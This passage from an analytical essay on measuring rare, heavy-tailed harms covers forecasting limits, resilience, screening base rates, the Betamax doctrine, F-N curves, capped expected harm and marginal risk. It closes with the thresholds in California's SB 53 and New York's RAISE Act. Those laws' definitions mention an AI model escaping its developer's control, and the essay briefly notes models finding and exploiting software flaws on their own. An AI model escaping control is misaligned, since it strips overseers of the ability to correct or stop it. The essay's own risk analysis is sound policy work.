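A third objection is that even if rare harms matter, governments cannot use estimates of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument about human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a probability can justify a restriction only if it has a sound basis. They consider three possible bases: similar past events, a reliable model, and the judgement of a forecaster with a good record. They find that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

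For comparison, they describe how scientists estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Like the estimates for wars and thefts, this is an extrapolation from a tail, but people understand the physical system well. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so forecasts vary widely. In the tournament that Clancy used, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

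Good forecasting records don't settle disagreements about rare risks, because a forecaster could exaggerate those risks enormously without anyone being able to tell. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the other would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

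They say that scoring is, by contrast, extremely sensitive to underestimates, because the first rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. But that penalty applies only to a forecast of exactly zero. A forecaster who says one in a million when the truth is one in 10,000 loses, on average, only about four times as much per forecast as one who says one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million. Both losses are so small that it would take a very long time to detect either error from a forecaster's record.

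Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think that only people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one reader asked how anyone could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. This is a fair reply. Permitting a dangerous technology also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, so people who want to permit it have to justify their numbers too.

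The objection is strong against precise figures for unprecedented events, but it does not apply to all rare harms. Analysts have records of reactor accidents, data breaches and thefts, so they can say which averages are plausible and why, even though the averages are uncertain.

The objection also doesn't support using the share of good uses instead. A company can measure that share to six decimal places, but if the average size of a harm is uncertain by a factor of 100, expected harm is too. Ignoring the tail because it is hard to estimate amounts to estimating its contribution as zero, which has no better basis than the estimates being rejected.

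### Whether resilience needs estimates of the tail

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, rejects cost-benefit analysis based on guessed probabilities and proposes two other goals. The first is to reduce the uncertainty, for example by funding research on how criminals actually use AI and requiring companies to report failures. The second is resilience, which means preparing before a shock so that harm is less likely and less severe. Examples include early warning systems, better software defences and legal protection for whistleblowers.

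Resilience reduces the need for estimates. A hospital that can run on paper records will cope better with a cyberattack, a software fault or a power cut, whatever the probability of each. But money spent on one precaution isn't available for another, and the best choice can depend on the tail. Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million, and a government can afford only one of two measures. One reduces every loss by 10%, and the other caps each loss at $1 billion.

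| Per incident | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss with neither measure | $3 million | $11 million |
| Saved by reducing every loss by 10% | $0.3 million | $1.1 million |
| Saved by limiting losses to $1 billion | $0.06 million | $5 million |

The general measure is about five times as good as the limit if the tail is lighter, but the limit is more than four times as good if the tail is heavier. A government that refused to estimate the tail could not choose between them. It could still justify spending up to $0.3 million per incident on the 10% reduction, which is worthwhile below that cost under either tail. Justifying such a policy takes only a plausible minimum for the expected harm, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer policies that make sense under a range of estimates.

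Not all of their proposals pass this test. *AI as Normal Technology* sorts resilience policies into four groups and describes three of them as helpful whatever happens. The fourth includes encouraging competition by releasing AI models openly, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if a superintelligent system is fairly unlikely or there would be enough warning to change course, so it relies on a rough judgement about the kind of probability they prefer not to estimate.

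Resilience also helps only if someone survives to recover. Stockpiles and backup systems reduce the damage from a pandemic or a failed power grid, but they would be useless against Kent's strangelet. If a harm leaves nobody able to recover, the only protection is to prevent it, and to decide how much prevention is worth, we need at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is.

Even where resilience would work, people tend to spend too little on it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the ability to coordinate a response when prevention fails. The benefits of such preparation are spread widely, while the costs fall on a few. Mengesha suggests borrowing advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent forums for coordination from nuclear safety and pandemic planning. Kapoor,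 Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A high share of good uses is likely to add to the neglect, because an emergency team will have little to do in most years and cutting its budget will look like an easy way to save money.

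## When a share is the right number, and what to report when it is not

The share of good uses works well as a measure when harms are all roughly the same size. Regulators also need it to work out who a restriction will burden, or how many innocent people a detector will flag.

### Harms of similar size

Fatal road crashes are close to an ideal case for reporting a share. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, counted 39,221 of them in 2022 and 37,654 in 2023, a fall of 4.0%. Deaths fell by 3.8%, from 42,514 to 40,901. The two figures moved together because nearly every fatal crash kills one person (the average in 2023 was 1.09), and a crash can kill only the people in or near a few vehicles. One of the deadliest in American history, at Chualar in California in 1963, killed 32 people, less than a thousandth of the deaths in 2023. The share of journeys that end in a fatal crash therefore gives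 the expected deaths per journey to within about 10%.

More generally, suppose the worst harm is at most k times as large as the mildest. If one technology's harmful share is more than k times another's, its expected harm per use is also higher. The share ranks most pairs of technologies correctly when k is 3, but hardly any of them reliably when k is a million.

A share is the right number only if the harms are also of the same kind. During the pandemic in 2020, Americans drove roughly 11% less. The crashes that police recorded fell by 22%, but deaths rose by about 7%. Crashes fell per mile as well as in total, so the share of journeys without a crash improved even though driving became more deadly. The share did not reflect the extra deaths because most recorded crashes injure nobody.

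### Restrictions and screening

The share also determines how much a general restriction costs for each harm it prevents. Suppose a security check adds 10 cents to the cost of each use and stops half of all harmful uses. If one use in a thousand is harmful, preventing one costs $200. If one in a million is harmful, it costs $200,000, nearly all of it paid by innocent people. That is worth spending to prevent a harmful use that does $10 million of damage, as with Technology A, but not to prevent a $1,000 fraud.

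Screening works in a similar way. Suppose one use in a million is dangerous, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of dangerous uses and 99% of harmless ones. Out of a million uses, it will flag about 10,000 harmless ones and probably the dangerous one too. A flagged use then has only about a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous.

This is a good reason not to punish anyone because of a flag alone. The detector is still useful, though, because a flag raises the chance of danger about a hundredfold. If reviewing a flagged use costs $10, reviewing all of them costs about $100,000 for each dangerous one. Whether that is worth paying depends, again, on the size of the harm.

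More detectors help if their errors are independent. A second detector with the same accuracy would leave about 100 harmless uses flagged by both, and a third would leave about one flagged by all three, while the chance of catching the dangerous use would fall only from 99% to 97%. But errors are seldom independent. For example, every detector triggered by the names of viruses will flag a virologist's legitimate question about them.

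### The Betamax test

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) established a rule in American copyright law that protects products with good uses. Universal and Disney had sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorders to tape the studios' programmes. The studios asked for damages and an order against selling the machines, but sought nothing from the people who did the taping.

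The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringements if the product is widely used for legitimate purposes, and added that the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court adapted this test from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary article with lawful uses is not liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe a patent. Without that limit, a patent holder could control the sale of things the patent doesn't cover. The two studios together supplied well under 10% of television programming, and a victory for them would have affected everyone who made or watched the rest.

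The test therefore protects the public's access to a product and doesn't depend on a percentage. In the studios' survey, 75.4% of owners used their machines at least half the time to record a programme and watch it later. In Sony's, 7.3% of all use was to record sports, whose leagues did not object. Although it had these figures, the Court declined to say how much lawful use is enough. It quoted the trial judge's view that a ban would be extremely harsh "whatever the future percentage of legal versus illegal home-use recording might be".

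The justices disagreed about the percentage in 2005, in a case against the file-sharing company Grokster. Justice Breyer estimated that about 10% of the files on its network were lawful. He thought this was similar to the roughly 9% of Betamax taping that copyright holders had authorised, and considered it enough. Justice Ginsburg did not think the evidence of lawful use was sufficient. The Court left the question open and ruled unanimously that a company can be liable if it encourages infringement, even if its product has lawful uses.

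The test did not measure total harm. The Court considered harm separately, when it decided whether home taping was a fair use of the programmes. It found that the studios had not shown that recording a programme to watch later was likely to harm them significantly. The loss from one taped programme is also small and bounded. If a court applied the same test to a product whose rare misuse could kill thousands of people, the product would pass because of its lawful uses, regardless of how many people its misuse killed.

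In 2003 the appeals judge Richard Posner came closer to weighing costs and benefits when he held that a file-sharing service with substantial infringing uses had to show that reducing them would be disproportionately expensive. That approach is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's latest decision on the subject. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that the Court overturned a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox, which had received more than 163,000 infringement notices in two years. Knowing about the infringement did not make Cox liable, because liability required that it had encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use.

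### Exceedance curves

When harms vary a lot in size, several other summaries are more useful than the share. An invented example shows how they differ. Technology C and Technology D each have a million uses a year, of which 99.9% are good and worth $16 each. C's 1,000 harmful uses each do between $1,000 and $19,000 of damage, with every amount in that range equally likely. D's harms follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 and an α of 1, so their mean is infinite unless something limits their size.

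An exceedance curve is a graph of how often harms of at least a given size are expected. These are some points on the two curves:

| Harm of at least | Technology C | Technology D |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 a year | 1,000 a year |
| $10,000 | 500 a year | 100 a year |
| $100,000 | never | 10 a year |
| $1 million | never | once a year |
| $100 million | never | once in 100 years |
| $1 billion | never | once in 1,000 years |

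D's median harm is $2,000, compared with $10,000 for C. In the median year, D causes a little under $9 million in total damage and C causes about $10 million. Someone who looked only at these medians would prefer D.

The last rows are also the least certain. Ten years of records would typically include one harm from D above $10 million, and would have only about a 10% chance of including one above $100 million. The curve should therefore mark where the data end and extrapolation begins. Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate the extrapolated part, and Trout and colleagues recommend developing such models for AI.

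When the harm is deaths, engineers call the graph an F-N curve, for the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactors by a similar curve in 1967, and regulators later drew limits on F-N curves for chemical plants and other hazardous sites. Hong Kong's limit and the guideline long used in the Netherlands are:

| Deaths in one accident | Hong Kong, most per year | Netherlands, most per year |
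|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

Hong Kong requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be ten times rarer, and treats accidents with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable at practically any frequency. The Dutch guideline requires the larger accident to be 100 times rarer. Britain's safety regulator has instead used a single limit, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is greater than one in 5,000 a year.

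On logarithmic axes, a Pareto tail has a slope of −α, the Hong Kong limit has a slope of −1, and the Dutch limit has a slope of −2. If a plant's accidents had an α below 2 and nothing limited the number of deaths, its curve would exceed the Dutch limit at some number of deaths, however rare the accidents were.

The F-N curve also gives the expected number of deaths per year, which is the sum of its heights at one death, two deaths, three deaths and so on. A plant exactly on the Hong Kong line, with no accident above 1,000 deaths, would kill about 0.0075 people a year on average, or one every 134 years.

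Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that limits of this kind can lead to inconsistent decisions, because a plant fails if its curve crosses the line at one point, even if the rest of the curve is far below it. The result also depends on the unit being judged, since a company whose site is slightly over the limit could split it into two sites that each pass, without making the neighbours any safer.

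### Expected harm with a stated cap

Technology C's average harm is $10,000 per harmful use, or $10 per use. Technology D has no such figure until someone chooses a cap. If no harm can exceed L and the smallest is m, the average for an α of 1 is

m × [1 + ln(L/m)]

The table shows what D's users and victims can expect together under different caps.

| Largest possible harm from D | Expected harm per use | Net value per use |
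|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10.21 | +$5.77 |
| $1 billion | $14.82 | +$1.17 |
| $10 billion | $17.12 | −$1.13 |
| $100 billion | $19.42 | −$3.44 |
| No limit | infinite | undefined |

C's net value is $5.98 per use, so D is about as good as C if D's worst harm is $10 million, but does more harm than good on average if it is $10 billion. If a report gives D's expected harm as $14.82 without stating the cap, readers can't see that the conclusion depends on it. Reporting the expected harm under two or three caps takes one extra line and lets readers who disagree about the worst case use the cap they find most plausible.

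The report should also state which losses the cap covers. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. A $100 billion cap on direct damage would leave out most of that loss.

### The average of the worst cases

Banks and insurers often report the average loss across a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%, which they call tail value at risk or expected shortfall. For C, the worst 1% of harms average about $18,900. For D, they start at $100,000 and average about $1.02 million if the cap is $1 billion. At that cap, the expected harms of C and D differ by less than half, but the averages for their worst 1% differ more than fiftyfold. The second comparison is more useful to anyone who wants to avoid very large losses,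 such as an insurer with limited reserves.

The $100,000 threshold is a common statistic called value at risk. It has the same fault as a share, because it would not change if every harm above it became a thousand times worse. Partly for this reason, international banking rules have moved from value at risk to expected shortfall for trading risks.

The average of the worst cases is infinite whenever the mean is, however small the fraction chosen. D's worst 1% average $1.48 million with a cap of $100 billion and have no finite average without a cap. An alternative is the median of the worst 1%, which for D is $200,000 under any of these caps. The median is stable because it doesn't depend on how bad the very worst harms are, so it is best reported next to a capped average. Neither figure includes benefits or how often harm happens, so tail averages are good for comparing dangers and setting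 reserves, but they aren't enough to decide whether a technology is worth having.

### The break-even disaster

When people can't agree on a cap or a probability, an analyst can calculate how bad or how likely a disaster would have to be to change the verdict. The earlier break-even formula gives the same kind of threshold for the share of harmful uses. For D, the break-even cap is about $3.2 billion, so people need only decide whether D could plausibly do more damage than that in one incident, which is easier than agreeing on an exact maximum.

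The same method works for probabilities. C produces a net benefit of about $6 million a year, assuming it never does more than $19,000 of damage at once. If it could instead cause a $10 billion disaster, the net benefit disappears once the annual chance of that disaster exceeds about one in 1,700. An engineer who is sure the chance is below one in a million can approve C without a more precise estimate.

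US government guidance on judging regulations, *Circular A-4* (2003), recommends break-even analysis when agencies cannot put a number on an important benefit or cost. Break-even analysis can show experts which disagreement matters, but it may not resolve it. If their estimates run from one in 100 to one in a million, a break-even point of one in 1,700 falls within that range, so they will still disagree about whether the true figure is above or below it.

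### Marginal risk

All these summaries can exaggerate a technology's harm if people would have suffered some of that harm anyway. Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what existing alternatives already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to AI models that anyone can download. Their framework has six steps:

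1. Identify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences already in place.
4. Look for evidence of additional risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that most studies skipped some of these steps. For example, a study might show that a model gives out information about dangerous viruses but not check whether a web search finds the same information. In their two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for making fake sexual images of real people. The first judgement was about the models of the time and has dated quickly, since models such as Claude Mythos Preview can now find and exploit unknown flaws on their own.

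Subtracting the harm that would happen anyway is right in principle, but we must also subtract the benefit that would happen anyway. Suppose that without D, its users would turn to an older product that does 80% as much harm at every size. With a $1 billion cap, D then adds $2.96 of harm per use instead of $14.82. But if the older product provides $14 of benefit per use, D adds only about $2 of benefit. D is therefore about $1 per use worse than the older product, although it is worth $1.17 per use compared with nothing.

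The main objection to marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. If ten successive releases each increase the danger by 10%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the danger ends up 2.6 times as high. Measuring each release against the danger at a fixed date avoids this problem, although the older the date, the less relevant the comparison is to the choices developers still have. A regulator can sensibly ask for both comparisons. The increase since the previous release helps in deciding whether to allow another, and the increase since the fixed date helps in deciding how much society should spend on defences.

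When several companies offer similar products, each can argue that withdrawing its own would prevent no harm because the others would remain. All of them could be right, and a rule that covered them all might still prevent a great deal of harm.

### Severity thresholds in law

Some laws on AI already define catastrophe by the size of the harm instead of by how common it is. The text of California's Senate Bill 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to either of these results in a single incident:

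- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property, or loss of it

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not depend on the share of uses that are harmless, so a model that meets it would still meet it after a billion harmless conversations.

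New York's RAISE Act now has the same thresholds. The version the governor signed in December 2025 set the first at 100 deaths (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lowered it to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and specifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The governor signed the replacement in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has adopted a nearly identical definition that takes effect on the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

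The threshold of 50 people is somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft of the California bill used 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If casualties followed a Pareto tail with an α of 1.4, the figure for terrorist attacks, a threshold of 50 would include about 2.6 times as many incidents as a threshold of 100.

Both the California and New York laws include a kind of marginal-risk test. They exclude risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from another source, unless that source is a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not a rival's chatbot. This partly answers the objection about accumulation, because one company's release does not lower the standard for the next.

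A threshold of this kind is one point on an exceedance curve, and the laws set no limit on how often harm of that size may happen. They require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and generally within 72 hours in New York, but they do not ban models that pose such a risk. This is a sensible use of a threshold, because deciding which developers must look for a danger takes much less knowledge than deciding how much of the danger to accept.

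The words "single incident" exclude a model that contributed to 1,000 separate deaths, as well as a harm spread as thinly as that of leaded petrol. Other laws would have to cover those cases. The state thresholds may not last long either. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.
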